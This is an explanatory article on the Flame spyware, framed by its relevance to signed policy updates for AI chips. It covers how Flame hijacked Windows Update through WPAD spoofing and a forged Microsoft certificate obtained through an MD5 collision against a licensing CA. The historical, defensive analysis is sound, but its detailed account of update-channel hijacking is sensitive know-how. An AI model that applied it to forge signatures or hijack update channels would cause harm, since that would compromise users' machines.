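# Flame's forged Microsoft certificate, the hijacking of Windows Update, and what they show about signed policy updates for AI chips

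## Flame, and how Windows decides that an update comes from Microsoft

Flame is a toolkit for spying on Windows computers. Security researchers in Iran, Russia and Hungary made it public in May 2012, after it had operated in the Middle East for at least two years and probably four. It recorded sound, keystrokes and screens, and copied documents. It could also spread to other machines on a victim's local network by impersonating Windows Update, the service Microsoft uses to distribute fixes for Windows. The file it delivered this way carried a valid Microsoft signature, although nobody at Microsoft had signed it. Flame's makers obtained the signature by exploiting two faults in a Microsoft licensing service. The service issued certificates that could sign code, and it still relied on MD5, a method of condensing data that cryptographers had broken years earlier.

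The case comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because some proposals would put a similar mechanism into the chips that train and run large AI models. An authorised party, perhaps a government or the manufacturer, would send each chip signed rules or a signed licence, which might limit how much computing the chip may do or set a date when it must stop. The chip would check the signature and then enforce the rules. Anyone who could produce a signature that the chip accepts could lift the limits or switch off other people's chips, and states would have the motive and the money to try. Windows Update is a useful precedent because it was a signed channel that reached a huge number of computers, somebody did impersonate it, and cryptographers have since reconstructed much of how they did it.

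### Who found Flame, and what it collected

A program nicknamed Wiper was deleting data across the Middle East, and the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, asked the Russian security company Kaspersky to find it. According to Kaspersky's *The Flame*, a set of questions and answers from 28 May 2012, the company's researchers found Flame while they were still looking for Wiper. MAHER, Iran's national computer emergency response team (CERT), had posted a notice about the same malware a day earlier, and CrySyS Lab, a Hungarian research group, announced its own findings on the same day as Kaspersky. A few hours later, according to Kaspersky's *The Roof Is on Fire*, Flame's command-and-control servers, which its operators used to control it and receive stolen data, went offline.

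Flame was very large for malware, at almost 20 megabytes when fully installed, with about twenty modules that its operators could add as needed. It copied network traffic, logged keystrokes, switched on the microphone and took screenshots when someone opened a program of interest, such as instant messaging. On computers with Bluetooth, it could also list nearby devices. A Kaspersky analyst told the Taipei Times (2012) that the attackers were especially interested in drawings made with AutoCAD, a technical design program.

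Most of the victims were in Iran. That newspaper printed an early count of 185 infections there, 95 in Israel and the Palestinian territories, 32 in Sudan and 29 in Syria. By the autumn of 2012 Kaspersky had seen about 700 infections and estimated the true number at 5,000 to 6,000, mostly in Iran and Sudan. Kaspersky's *New investigation points to three new Flame-related malicious programs* reports evidence that fits this estimate. The operators had mistakenly left traces on one server, and analysts worked out from them that more than 5,000 infected machines had sent it over five gigabytes of data in a week. These numbers are small for a worm, and the operators seem to have kept them small on purpose. They infected a few dozen machines, looked at what came back, removed Flame from the ones that didn't interest them and started again.

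The date when this began is harder to establish because Flame's makers had given its files false creation dates from the 1990s. At first, Kaspersky could show activity only from early 2010. Its researchers later found a variant from 2008, and the BBC's *Flame* reported their finding that the operators had been registering internet domains since that year. CrySyS Lab thought a preliminary version might date back to 2007, because the security company Webroot had encountered one of its files then.

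### Stuxnet and the question of who built it

Flame's discovery raised the question of whether it came from the same people as Stuxnet, the worm that damaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Kaspersky first said that the two had no major similarities, but its *Back to Stuxnet* withdrew that claim two weeks later. In October 2010, Kaspersky's automatic system had classified an unknown sample as a variant of Stuxnet. The analysts saw no resemblance, assumed the system was wrong, and renamed the file. When they later searched their archive for early versions of Flame, they found that the sample was one. It closely matched "resource 207", a component of the 2009 version of Stuxnet that helped the worm spread on USB drives and gain higher privileges through a Windows flaw that was not yet public. The 2010 versions no longer had this component.

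Kaspersky inferred from this that there were two teams, each with its own platform by 2007 or 2008, and thought that the Stuxnet team had worked from Flame's source code, not just finished modules. This matters because anyone who captures malware can reuse its finished modules, whereas source code normally stays with the people who write it. Cooperation is the most likely explanation, though theft of the source code would leave the same evidence.

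The attribution to particular countries comes from the press. On 19 June 2012 the Washington Post, citing unnamed Western officials with knowledge of the effort, reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together. According to a summary by the French news agency AFP, *US, Israel made Flame virus to thwart Iran* (2012), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA had worked on it with Israel's military to gather intelligence for a campaign of cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear programme. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012), the newspaper got no comment from either agency or from the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees them.

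Some firmer evidence appeared later, though it is not confirmation. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, passed journalists talking points that NSA staff had written in April 2013 for a meeting with GCHQ, the agency's British counterpart. The NSA's *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ* includes "Iran's discovery of FLAME" in a list of events that the two agencies had worked on jointly, along with the storming of the British embassy in Tehran. When the list recurs further down, the entry reads "Iran's discovery of computer network exploitation tools on their networks in 2012 and 2013". TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) took this to mean that the Americans and British had worked to contain the damage. That is a fair reading, since the NSA staff were writing about how to keep "mission continuity", which they would not need to plan for if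 the malware had nothing to do with them. But the entry would also make sense if Flame belonged to a partner, or if the agencies feared that Iran's investigators would go on to find other tools. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015), which first published the talking points, states flatly that Israel deployed Flame but offers no separate evidence.

*Flame 2.0* (Guerrero-Saade and Cutler, 2019) later added a weaker lead, a signature name that tentatively ties Flame to the codename GOSSIPGIRL. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Researchers Rediscover an Old Flame*, the codename had appeared in a 2010 presentation inside Canada's signals intelligence agency, and the two researchers grouped Flame, Stuxnet and a related spying program, Duqu, under it. But a codename that an American ally uses for a group of hackers does not identify a country.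 The claim that the United States and Israel built Flame therefore still depends on what the officials told the Post, with code and leaked papers that agree with it. There is much less doubt that some state was behind Flame. Kaspersky concluded this from the choice of targets, the program's complexity and the absence of any attempt to steal money.

### How a computer checks an update

Kaspersky's first report said that Flame had infected fully patched Windows 7 machines over the network, which made its analysts suspect an unknown vulnerability. The explanation came out a week later. *Microsoft Update and The Nightmare Scenario* (Mikko, 2012), a post on the blog of the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure, described a Flame module that placed itself between a computer and Microsoft's update servers and dropped a file named WUSETUPV.EXE, whose signature led back to Microsoft. Mikko put the number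 of Windows computers that got updates from Microsoft at about 900 million.

An update travels over networks that Microsoft does not control and may pass through a company's own update server or a proxy, any of which could alter it. The protection therefore has to be in the file itself, as a hash, a signature and a chain of certificates.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. MD5, which Ron Rivest designed in 1991, produces a 128-bit hash, and changing a single letter of the input gives a completely different result. The publisher then signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret. Only that key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

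The arithmetic is easy to follow with numbers far too small for real use. Take a toy hash function that adds up the digits of the data and keeps the last digit of the sum. An update consisting of the digits 314151 has the sum 15, so its hash is 5. RSA, the signature method that was most often paired with MD5, works with remainders. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key the number 7. The publisher raises the hash to the power of its private key and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

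5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14.

The signature is 14. A computer that receives the update raises 14 to the third power, gets 2,744, divides by 33 and finds the remainder 5. It also computes the hash of the update and gets 5. The two numbers match, so it accepts the update. If someone had changed the last digit of the update to a 2, the hash would have been 6 and the check would have failed.

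The computer still needs a way to establish whose public key it is using. It does this with a certificate, a signed statement that binds a public key to a name and to certain permitted uses. A certificate authority, or CA, is a body or service that signs certificates. Its own key needs a certificate too, and the chain continues up to a root, a key that the device trusts without further proof because the manufacturer installed it. A CA between the root and the final signer is an intermediate CA. For an imaginary software maker, Acme, the chain looks like this.

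| What the computer checks | Whose private key signed it | Where the computer finds the matching public key |
|---|---|---|
| The update file | Acme Update Signer | In the certificate of Acme Update Signer |
| The certificate of Acme Update Signer | Acme Intermediate CA | In the certificate of Acme Intermediate CA |
| The certificate of Acme Intermediate CA | Acme Root | In the computer's own store of trusted roots |

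The update file and the lower certificates can all arrive over a hostile network, because the computer can check each one's signature using the next row. Only the root certificate must already be on the computer. Vendors do this so they can lock away the root's private key and use it a few times a year, while using the lower keys for daily signing.

In its basic form, the check succeeds for any chain that ends at the trusted root, not only the chain Acme intended for updates. If Acme Root has also certified a CA for some unrelated business, a certificate from that branch passes the signature checks too, so the verifier needs some other way to tell the branches apart.

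### Permitted uses, critical extensions and revocation

X.509, the standard that sets the format of these certificates, includes an extended key usage (EKU) field that lists what a key may do, such as sign code or identify a website. Software that verifies a program should refuse a certificate whose EKU lists only websites. A certificate without the field has no such limit of its own, so omitting it is dangerous. Windows also applies an EKU in a CA's certificate to every certificate below that CA, so a vendor that omits the field there can leave the whole branch unrestricted.

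The EKU is one of a certificate's optional fields, called extensions. Anyone may define new extensions, and old software cannot know what they mean, so the issuer marks each one as critical or not. Software that meets an unfamiliar extension may skip it if it is not critical, but must reject the entire certificate if it is. This rule can protect a system by accident. If a certificate has a critical extension that only one product understands, all other software that follows the rule will reject the certificate, even if the issuer forgot to restrict its uses.

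If something goes wrong with a certificate, the issuer or the device maker can revoke it by telling devices to stop trusting it before it expires. Devices may fetch a list of revoked serial numbers from the CA, ask a server about a single certificate, or receive a blocklist with an update. Microsoft responded to Flame by adding three certificates to Windows' list of untrusted ones and, as Mikko pointed out, sent out the change through Microsoft Update. Revoking an intermediate CA cuts off every certificate below it. This is sometimes the only remedy, because a CA cannot list the serial number of a certificate it does not know exists.

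### What a signature covers

All these checks rely on signatures like the one in the toy example, where the publisher signed only the hash, 5, and not the update itself. The digits of 92653 add up to 25, so its hash is also 5, and the signature 14 is valid for it too. A computer that receives 92653 with that signature will accept it, however carefully it checks, because the publisher's signature on that hash is genuine. In general, if H is the hash function and H(a) = H(b), then every valid signature on a is also a valid signature on b.

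A collision is two different pieces of data with the same hash. Every hash function has collisions, since there are more possible inputs than hashes. Its security depends on nobody being able to find them, but people can find collisions in MD5. Matching a hash that someone else has already fixed remains very hard, so an attacker cannot simply take last month's Windows update and make a malicious file with the same hash. But an attacker who prepares both pieces of data can make them collide, and then only has to persuade the signer to sign the harmless one.

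A certificate is also data, and a CA signs its hash. Flame's makers attacked this step rather than the signature on the update file. Fillinger and Stevens's *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* describes how the attackers got part of Microsoft's certificate system to sign an innocuous-looking certificate with the same MD5 hash as a second certificate, which could sign code. The signature was therefore valid for both. A certificate's permitted uses and any critical extensions are covered by the same hash as its name and key, so the attackers could leave unwanted restrictions out of the second certificate.

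## How Flame placed itself between a computer and Windows Update

Flame's signed file could only infect a computer that downloaded it, and Windows computers download updates from Microsoft or from a server that their own organisation runs. Flame therefore had to become a man in the middle, an attacker who relays the traffic between two parties and can alter it. Its modules SNACK, MUNCH and GADGET did this. In the example below, a clean computer running a fully patched copy of Windows 7 has the address 10.0.0.9 on an office network, and another machine on the same network, 10.0.0.5, is already infected with Flame.

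### The search for a proxy

Many organisations send their web traffic through a proxy, a computer that fetches pages and files for the others. Windows can find the proxy automatically through Web Proxy Auto-Discovery (WPAD), so staff don't have to enter its address on every machine. A computer using WPAD looks for a machine named "wpad" and downloads a settings file, wpad.dat, from it. If the network's directory of names has no entry for "wpad", the computer can broadcast the name to its neighbours through the NetBIOS Name Service, an old Windows protocol. Any neighbour can reply, and the computer cannot check that the reply comes from a real proxy.

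According to Kaspersky, SNACK read every network packet that reached the infected machine and picked out the name requests. When 10.0.0.9 broadcast a request for "wpad", SNACK replied with the address of its own machine, 10.0.0.5. The operators could also have SNACK reply only to a list of addresses, which fits their habit of infecting few machines.

The trick was well known by then and needed no special skill. In *MS09-008 DNS and WINS server security update in more detail*, Van Horenbeeck (2009) described Microsoft's repair of two WPAD faults and warned that clients might still reach the wrong WPAD server in other ways. In *Flame Spoofed the Windows Update Mechanism to Infect Computers*, Prince (2012) reported that Symantec, a security company that analysed Flame separately, had noted that many public hacking tools could already hijack WPAD over NetBIOS.

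### The proxy file and the prepared answers

The clean computer now requested wpad.dat from 10.0.0.5, where MUNCH was running as a small web server. MUNCH started only if the infected machine was running none of the antivirus programs, firewalls and network monitors listed in Flame's configuration, since these might have alerted the user.

A wpad.dat file is a short program that Windows runs with the name of each site it is about to contact. The program returns either an instruction to connect directly or the address of a proxy. Flame's version computed the MD5 hash of the site's name and returned 10.0.0.5 as the proxy if the hash was on a stored list. Storing hashes hid the names from anyone who opened the file. This step did not rely on MD5's weakness to collisions. Kaspersky worked out eight of the names, all Microsoft update or download servers, such as update.microsoft.com. It could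 not identify every hash, so the list may have included other sites.

In Symantec's account in Prince, all of the victim's web traffic instead passed through the infected machine. Kaspersky's description of the code in the file is more specific and probably right. The method Kaspersky describes would also have been harder to notice, because ordinary browsing would not have been rerouted.

Windows checks for updates every 24 hours by default, according to *WSUSpect* (Stone and Chapman, 2015), a paper on attacks against company update servers. At its next check, 10.0.0.9 would connect to MUNCH. Programs that make web requests usually include an identity string, called the User-Agent, and MUNCH compared it with four patterns. One matched the Windows Update client and another the Windows service that looks for proxies. A browser would have sent a different string, so an employee who opened a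 Microsoft page in one would not have received Flame's files.

MUNCH then compared the requested address with a second set of patterns, which covered Windows versions from 2000 to 7, and returned the file prepared for that request. Many of these addresses contain the word "SelfUpdate". The Windows Update client also needs updates, and it checks for a newer version of itself by downloading a small archive named wuident.cab. A log in Microsoft's *Optional Component Setup Log Diagnoser* shows a genuine client attempting this download, and MUNCH had its own wuident.cab ready. The addresses and file names suggest that Flame posed as a new version of the update client. Microsoft later singled out this step in its repair.

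### Genuine Microsoft files beside the forged ones

Most of the prepared files were CAB archives, a compressed format that Microsoft uses for updates. Many of them were real. Kaspersky listed the contents, signer and signing date of each one, and these entries are typical:

| What the archive contained | Signer | Signing date |
|---|---|---|
| Text file for the self-update check on Windows XP | Microsoft Corporation | 25 May 2005 |
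| File that redirects XP clients to the right server | Microsoft Corporation | 16 June 2005 |
| Authorisation file | Microsoft Corporation | 5 June 2008 |
| Text file for the self-update check on Vista and Windows 7 | MS | 28 December 2010 |
| WuSetupV.exe, for Vista and Windows 7 | MS | 28 December 2010 |
| Setup files for XP, including Wusetup.ocx | MS | 28 December 2010 |
| Setup files for several older versions, including Wusetup.ocx | MS | 10 November 2011 |

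The genuine files are signed by "Microsoft Corporation", while the forged certificate bears the name "MS". The real archives seem to have come from Microsoft's update service. Anyone can download such a file and pass it on, and its signature stays valid because it covers only the contents. Flame's makers therefore had to forge only the files they wanted to change. One of these was the text file for Vista and Windows 7, which contained no program. Presumably they altered it so that the client would treat a newer version as available.

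The "MS" dates fall in two groups, eleven months apart, so the operators were still preparing new files half a year before researchers exposed them. Other evidence supports the earlier date. *Spreading the Flame*, a separate analysis by the antivirus company McAfee, found that Flame's makers compiled the downloader on 27 December 2010 and signed it the next morning. *‘Gadget’ in the middle*, a post on Kaspersky's Securelist blog, gives the same two dates and adds that Flame's makers put the program into its archive on 11 January 2011. The archive date doesn't quite fit the table, because they couldn't have signed the archive before packing it. Perhaps the table gives the date on the program inside.

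### From WuSetupV.exe to an infected machine

Flame presented the false update as the "Desktop Gadget Platform", which would let the user display gadgets on the desktop. It used eight archives to infect one computer, and the important one held WuSetupV.exe, a 28-kilobyte program far smaller than the full Flame toolkit. Windows found a valid signature that led back to Microsoft, so it ran the program without a warning. On Windows XP and older versions, Wusetup.ocx did the same job.

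WuSetupV.exe was only a downloader. It collected general information about the computer, including its time zone, and sent it in a request for a page from a machine named MSHOME-F3BE293C. No real computer had that name. It was the other name that SNACK was watching for, so 10.0.0.5 replied again and the request went to MUNCH, which returned mssecmgr.ocx, Flame's main module. WuSetupV.exe saved the module under a temporary name, loaded it and started its installation routine, which infected 10.0.0.9 as well.

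Flame's makers could change most of these steps without rewriting the modules. The lists of names, patterns and prepared files were entries in a configuration database with thousands of options, and small scripts controlled whether Flame attacked a particular request.

### Why HTTPS did not stop it

The Windows Update client of that time fell back to plain HTTP when it could not set up a secure connection, so Flame never had to imitate Microsoft's HTTPS certificate. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, should have blocked the attack before any file arrived, because it requires a server to present a certificate for its own name and prove that it holds the matching private key. The attackers would have needed to pass as update.microsoft.com, which is a different task from signing code. A server using HTTP does not have to prove who it is, and a man in the middle can always make a secure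 connection fail by refusing it or not replying. MUNCH could then serve its files over HTTP.

Microsoft sent update files unencrypted, and the computer checked each one against its signature and its expected hash. The hash came from the update's metadata, which described the update and included its download location. Microsoft's *Secure the WSUS 3.0 SP2 Deployment* explains that only this metadata travels over an encrypted connection in Windows Server Update Services (WSUS), the software that companies use to run their own update servers, and that Microsoft's public service works in the same way.

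The hash is a useful second check as long as the metadata really comes from Microsoft. If an attacker swaps the file on its way to the computer and forges a signature for it, the computer still rejects the file because its hash is wrong. But if the attacker also supplies the metadata, he can write in the hash of his own file, and the check succeeds. Once the client had fallen back to HTTP, an attacker could supply both the file and the metadata. The signature was the only barrier left, because it was the only check that depended on a secret the attacker was not supposed to have.

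That barrier was also weaker than it needed to be. Reavey (2012), in *Security Advisory 2718704 collision attack details WU update rollout*, wrote for Microsoft that the update client trusted packages "so long as they are signed with a Microsoft certificate". It did not require a certificate meant for updates, so it accepted one that descended from a licensing service and should never have been able to sign Windows code.

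Reavey also wrote that an attacker could spoof Windows Update only by combining an unauthorised certificate with a man-in-the-middle position, and Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2718704* (2012) extends this to "all cases". That was probably too strong for companies whose own update servers did not use HTTPS. Three years later Stone and Chapman attacked such a setup, which was the default, without forging a certificate. They intercepted the update metadata and inserted an invented update that made the computer download PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running commands, and run it with commands of their choice. The signature check succeeded because Microsoft had signed PsExec, but the signature did not cover the commands, which were in the metadata. The commands ran with the highest privileges on the machine.

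Any signed channel has this weakness if the signature covers a file but not the order to use it, because an attacker who controls the connection can then misuse genuine files. *5.1 Security Considerations*, part of Microsoft's specification of the update protocol, gives another example, in which a false server could tell computers to uninstall their patches. It strongly recommends protecting all metadata with an encrypted connection for this reason. According to Microsoft's *Windows Update security*, Windows Update now refuses to exchange metadata with a server unless the server's certificate comes from the expected Microsoft issuer, but update files may still travel over plain HTTP. Microsoft explains that other companies' servers deliver many of the files, so an encrypted connection to one of them would not prove that the file is Microsoft's.

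### What had to be in place, and the suspected zero-day

SNACK could reply only to name requests that reached its machine, which in practice meant requests from the same local network, so the operators first needed an infected computer on that network. The victim's proxy setting also had to be "Auto", as Securelist pointed out. A computer with a fixed proxy, or with automatic detection switched off, would never have requested wpad.dat and would have contacted Microsoft as usual.

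Mikko thought the operators might also have used the method to infect a chosen computer for the first time. That is possible, but they would still have needed to control a machine on the same network, so GADGET does not explain how Flame first entered an organisation.

This helps explain the infections of fully patched Windows 7 machines, which had puzzled Kaspersky at first. Its analysts had suspected a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about and so has not fixed. That is the natural explanation when malware reaches a fully patched computer over the network with no action by the user. They had also searched Flame's code for a zero-day exploit, because a program this sophisticated seemed likely to have one.

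Kaspersky found that Flame's update modules did not have to exploit a programming error in Windows 7, because the update client downloaded and ran their file as it would any other update. Even fully patched computers were vulnerable, since the infection came through the process that installs patches. Kaspersky called this better than any zero-day and compared it to a "god mode" cheat code in a video game. The comparison is fair, although the method needed a foothold on the network, which some zero-days do not. Kaspersky did not rule out that Flame used a zero-day for the first infection in each organisation.

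## How a licensing service came to issue certificates that could sign Windows code

The signature on Flame's false update came from Microsoft's Terminal Server Licensing Service. Terminal Services, as the product was then called, let many people work on one Windows server from their own computers, and the licensing service made sure that customers paid for each person or device. Reavey (2012), in *Microsoft releases Security Advisory 2718704*, admitted that the service used an outdated algorithm, MD5, and that its certificates had permission to sign code. On older versions of Windows, that permission alone let an attacker sign code without exploiting MD5.

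### What a customer received on activation

Suppose a hospital wants 200 employees to use remote desktops. Its administrator sets up a licence server, a Windows machine that issues licences, and activates it over the internet. As a post on berkes.ca explains, the server creates a key pair and requests a certificate for it from Microsoft, whose system signs the certificate automatically. The server keeps the private key and can then issue licences, which are themselves certificates, to the employees' computers.

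Ryan (2012), who had worked on certificates at Microsoft, writes in *Flame and Certificate Revocation* that this was not a bad design in itself. Ryan notes that fairly short-lived certificates made customers keep their licences current, and that Microsoft could build the system quickly from technology it already had.

Microsoft intended the certificate only to prove that a licence server was genuine. When Microsoft (2012) investigated Flame, it found that the same certificate let customers sign code in Microsoft's name without access to the company's internal signing systems. The hospital's administrator could have written a program and signed it with the licence server's private key, and older Windows computers would have accepted it as Microsoft's. The certificates were misissued, since Microsoft had signed them but they granted more than it intended. US-CERT's *Microsoft Windows Unauthorized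 Digital Certificates* (2012), an alert from the American government's computer emergency team, warned that people could misuse any certificate from the licensing CA.

Ryan examined an ordinary licence certificate, which Windows keeps in its registry, and found little sign of care. Every customer's certificate had the same name, "Terminal Services LS", and the CA above it was always called "Microsoft LSRA PA". The certificate's links to a list of revoked certificates and to its issuer's certificate did not work. Its public key was only 512 bits long, and researchers had broken a key of that length in 1999. A certificate contains no secrets, so anyone with a copy of a customer's certificate could in principle have computed the private key, even without being a customer.

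Ryan also claims that every customer had a CA key and could issue any number of code-signing certificates in any name, including Microsoft's. That is probably too strong for the Windows versions in use by 2012. Microsoft later recovered the five extensions of the licence certificate that Flame's makers had obtained, and none of them is "basic constraints", the field that marks a certificate's holder as a CA. A customer could sign programs with its own certificate, but a correctly working Windows should have rejected any further certificates the customer issued under it.

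Ryan describes a certificate from 2002 that somebody had issued under an ordinary licence certificate. This worked only because older versions of Windows mishandled basic constraints, a fault Microsoft later fixed. He suspects that the attacker wanted to log in to a server as a user called "PORTATILE", but stresses that he is guessing. The certificate came from a web page about avoiding Terminal Services licences, so a simpler explanation seems to be that the attacker wanted free licences. Either way, at least one outsider had found a way to abuse the licensing certificates ten years before Flame became public.

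### From Microsoft Root Authority to "MS"

Windows could accept code signed with these certificates because Microsoft had put the licensing service under Microsoft Root Authority, one of the roots it kept for its products. It had a separate hierarchy for matters such as employees' email and smart cards. Ryan thinks Microsoft chose a product root so that it could reuse an existing Windows check for whether a certificate chain ends at one of those roots. The company needed a root it controlled, because otherwise people could have made their own licences, and using an existing root meant it did not have to maintain a new list on every computer. Ryan calls this placement the largest mistake in the design.

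A program that wants to know whether code comes from Microsoft typically checks that the chain ends at a product root and that the signer's certificate may be used for code signing. The licensing certificates met both conditions. Unmitigated Risk's *MSRC 2718704 and Nested EKU enforcement*, a post on Ryan's blog, sets out the permitted uses at each level of the chain above the forged certificate:

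| Certificate | Uses it lists | Uses Windows allows |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Root Authority | None | No restriction |
| Microsoft Enforced Licensing Intermediate PCA | Code signing, key pack licences, licence server verification | The same three |
| Microsoft Enforced Licensing Registration Authority CA | Code signing, licence server verification | The same two |
| Microsoft LSRA PA | None | Code signing, licence server verification |
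| MS | None | Code signing, licence server verification |

The table takes the third certificate's name from the signature details that McAfee extracted from Flame's downloader. The blog gives a slightly different name.

The right-hand column follows from the rule that an EKU in a CA's certificate also applies to everything below it. Let L be the set of uses that a certificate lists, and let L include every possible use if the certificate has no EKU field. Then

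allowed uses of a certificate = allowed uses of its issuer ∩ L,

where ∩ means the uses that appear in both sets. The intermediate PCA allows three uses, and the registration authority below it lists only two of them, so two remain. "Microsoft LSRA PA" lists nothing, which removes nothing, and the same two uses pass down to it and then to "MS". An ordinary "Terminal Services LS" certificate also lists nothing and inherits the same two.

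Code signing was therefore permitted for every certificate that "Microsoft LSRA PA" signed. Neither its own certificate nor those below it mention code signing, so an engineer who inspected only a customer's certificate would not have seen the permission. Microsoft could have removed it for the whole branch by deleting code signing from just one list, either the intermediate PCA's or the registration authority's. Microsoft did not explain in its June 2012 posts why code signing was on those lists.

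The inheritance rule also limited the damage: because the intermediate PCA did not list website authentication as a use, no certificate in the branch could impersonate a website to a program that relied on Windows' own checks. Not all X.509 software followed this rule. The internet standard for certificates says only that the EKU field will generally appear in certificates at the end of a chain, and does not explain what it means in a CA's certificate. Ryan had tried without success to get the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the standard, to adopt Windows' interpretation. Some programs, including Adobe Reader X according to Ryan, copied Microsoft's list of trusted roots but did their own checking. If such a program ignored the EKU in CA certificates, it could have accepted "MS" for any use.

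### Before Windows Vista, and from Vista on

On versions of Windows before Vista, an attacker could sign code with an ordinary licence certificate. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* states that this required no MD5 collision. Microsoft had warned two days earlier that other attackers might use this method. They would still have needed a man-in-the-middle position, but no expertise in cryptanalysis.

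The licence certificates contained the Microsoft Hydra extension, named after Microsoft's term for Terminal Services. It held the text "TLS~BASIC". Microsoft had marked the extension as critical, so software that does not understand it is supposed to reject the whole certificate. The general certificate-checking code in Windows did not understand it. That code has followed the rule since Vista, but older versions let the certificates through.

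The extension therefore protected Vista and Windows 7 by accident, since it had nothing to do with code signing. If a later update had made the general checking code recognise Hydra, ordinary licence certificates might have become usable for signing code on new systems too. Flame's makers wanted to infect computers running Vista and Windows 7, so they needed the collision to get rid of the extension.

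Sources disagree about whether Windows Vista was exposed. In a footnote to *Counter-Cryptanalysis* (2013), Marc Stevens, a cryptanalyst at CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, writes that any licence certificate could be used to attack "Windows Vista and earlier versions" directly. Microsoft lists Vista among the protected systems, and it is the better authority here because it wrote the checking code and explained how the code's behaviour had changed. Stevens cites that explanation in the same paper, so the footnote is probably a slip.

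Ryan's account of Windows XP is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's. He writes that Service Pack 3 for XP, released in April 2008, contained the same checking code as Vista. Vista's share of the Windows computers on the internet peaked at 23 percent in October 2009, so if only Vista and later systems were protected, about three quarters of those computers were still exposed then. If Service Pack 3 also protected XP, and every XP user had installed it within a year, which Ryan admits is optimistic, about 95 percent of them were safe by 2009.

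Microsoft's explanation makes no exception for Windows XP Service Pack 3. Microsoft also cited the danger to systems older than Vista as a reason for its emergency update, and Service Pack 3 was one of the few such systems it still supported. XP's exposure would help explain the urgency, but so could the exposure of Windows Server 2003. The advisory's list of affected systems doesn't settle the question, because the forged certificate worked on every version and the list includes them all. It is safest to assume that XP remained exposed until Microsoft revoked the licensing CAs in June 2012.

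### Which fault mattered more

The post on berkes.ca argues that the press paid too much attention to the MD5 attack and too little to Microsoft's handling of its certificates. That seems right. It goes further and says that either fault alone could compromise Microsoft's code signing on many systems, which is true only of the permission to sign code. A forged certificate has the same issuer as its sibling and inherits the same uses. If the licensing branch had not allowed code signing, a collision could have produced only another certificate for verifying licence servers. The possible cases, on Microsoft's account of Vista, are these:

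| The licensing service's certificates | Windows before Vista | Vista and later |
|---|---|---|
| Allow code signing and use MD5, as they did | An ordinary licence certificate can sign code | Only a forged certificate can sign code |
| Allow code signing but use a sound hash function | An ordinary licence certificate can sign code | No certificate from the service can sign code |
| Use MD5 but do not allow code signing | No certificate from the service can sign code | No certificate from the service can sign code |

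Removing the certificates' permission to sign code would have protected all computers without Microsoft having to change the cryptography, while replacing MD5 would have protected only newer ones.

### How MD5 survived

Microsoft knew that MD5 was unsafe for certificates. Researchers found the first collisions in 2004. In 2007, Stevens and two colleagues published a more flexible kind, the chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker chooses how both pieces of data begin. At the end of 2008, Stevens and others used one to create a false CA that browsers trusted. According to CWI (2012), this persuaded Microsoft and several governments to stop CAs from using MD5 in signatures from 15 January 2009. Stevens and his colleagues published the source code of their attack in June 2009, believing that no CA would still be signing with MD5.

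The licensing service went on using MD5. CWI called this "an important oversight" and argued that any knowledgeable attacker could have exploited it from June 2009. CWI also observed that Microsoft had been giving its licensing customers "unwarranted code-signing abilities" that did not depend on a collision.

Microsoft's deadline applied to outside CAs that wanted Windows to trust their roots. Ryan notes that Microsoft's own roots were not formally part of that programme, though he would have expected them to meet the same requirements. Microsoft therefore seems to have had no equally effective check on its own CAs. Ryan also thinks Microsoft's internal security reviews, which were in full force by then, should have caught the problem.

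Microsoft was still creating new CA certificates with MD5 almost eleven months after the deadline, which looks worse than failing to switch off an old system. The licensing certificates go back to at least April 1999, and Microsoft rebuilt the hierarchy around 2004, but the certificate of the intermediate PCA in Flame's chain dates from 10 December 2009. Ryan found that every certificate in that chain used MD5. Most likely, somebody renewed the chain with its existing settings, since there was no advantage in choosing MD5 afresh, but Microsoft has not confirmed this.

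The deadline also did not apply to existing signatures. Stevens points out that Windows continued to accept old MD5 signatures because a software maker cannot easily replace every signature that has spread beyond its control. This mattered less for Flame because the attack needed a new MD5 signature from the licensing service.

Ronald Cramer, who headed CWI's cryptology group, likewise said in TechWeekEurope's *Microsoft ‘Oversight’ Helped Flame Spread* that if Microsoft had blocked MD5 everywhere, Flame would not have spread by this method, though its makers might have found another. This holds for Vista and Windows 7, but on older systems Flame's makers could still have signed the same fake update with an ordinary licence certificate.

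### What Microsoft said about Windows Update in 2011

Nine months before Microsoft revoked the licensing CAs, it had assured customers that nobody could misuse Windows Update in this way. The assurance followed a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that Windows and the major browsers trusted. Computerwoche's *Microsoft blacklists all DigiNotar certificates* reported 531 fraudulent certificates, including seven for Microsoft-related domains such as update.microsoft.com and windowsupdate.com. Customers wanted to know whether the attackers could now send them false updates.

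Microsoft's *Protecting yourself from attacks that leverage fraudulent DigiNotar digital certificates* (2011) said that Windows Update was "not at risk, even to an attacker with a fraudulent certificate", because the update client would install only files "signed by the actual Microsoft root CA certificate", which Microsoft issued and secured itself. In a companion post, Microsoft added that the service had several ways of checking that its content was legitimate.

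This answer was correct for DigiNotar. An attacker with one of the fraudulent certificates could pose as update.microsoft.com over HTTPS, but the client would have rejected a program signed with one because DigiNotar's certificates did not descend from a Microsoft root.

But both the description of the check and the general conclusion were wrong. The root did not have to sign an update itself, and the licensing service had been issuing certificates that the client on older systems would accept. Even if Microsoft kept the root's private key safe, thousands of other keys could still sign on the root's behalf. The additional checks also did little once the client had fallen back to plain HTTP.

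When Microsoft published the assurance in early September 2011, the "MS" certificate was a year and a half into its stated validity period, and Flame's makers had signed their downloader eight months earlier. Microsoft does not seem to have known. In a June 2012 explanation signed by Jonathan Ness, the engineer who had also signed the 2011 post, the company said it began investigating its signing systems after finding that someone could exploit the old algorithm. To make the 2011 claim safely, Microsoft would have had to list every CA under its product roots and check which uses each one passed on to the certificates below it.

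## How an MD5 collision moved Microsoft's signature to a forged certificate

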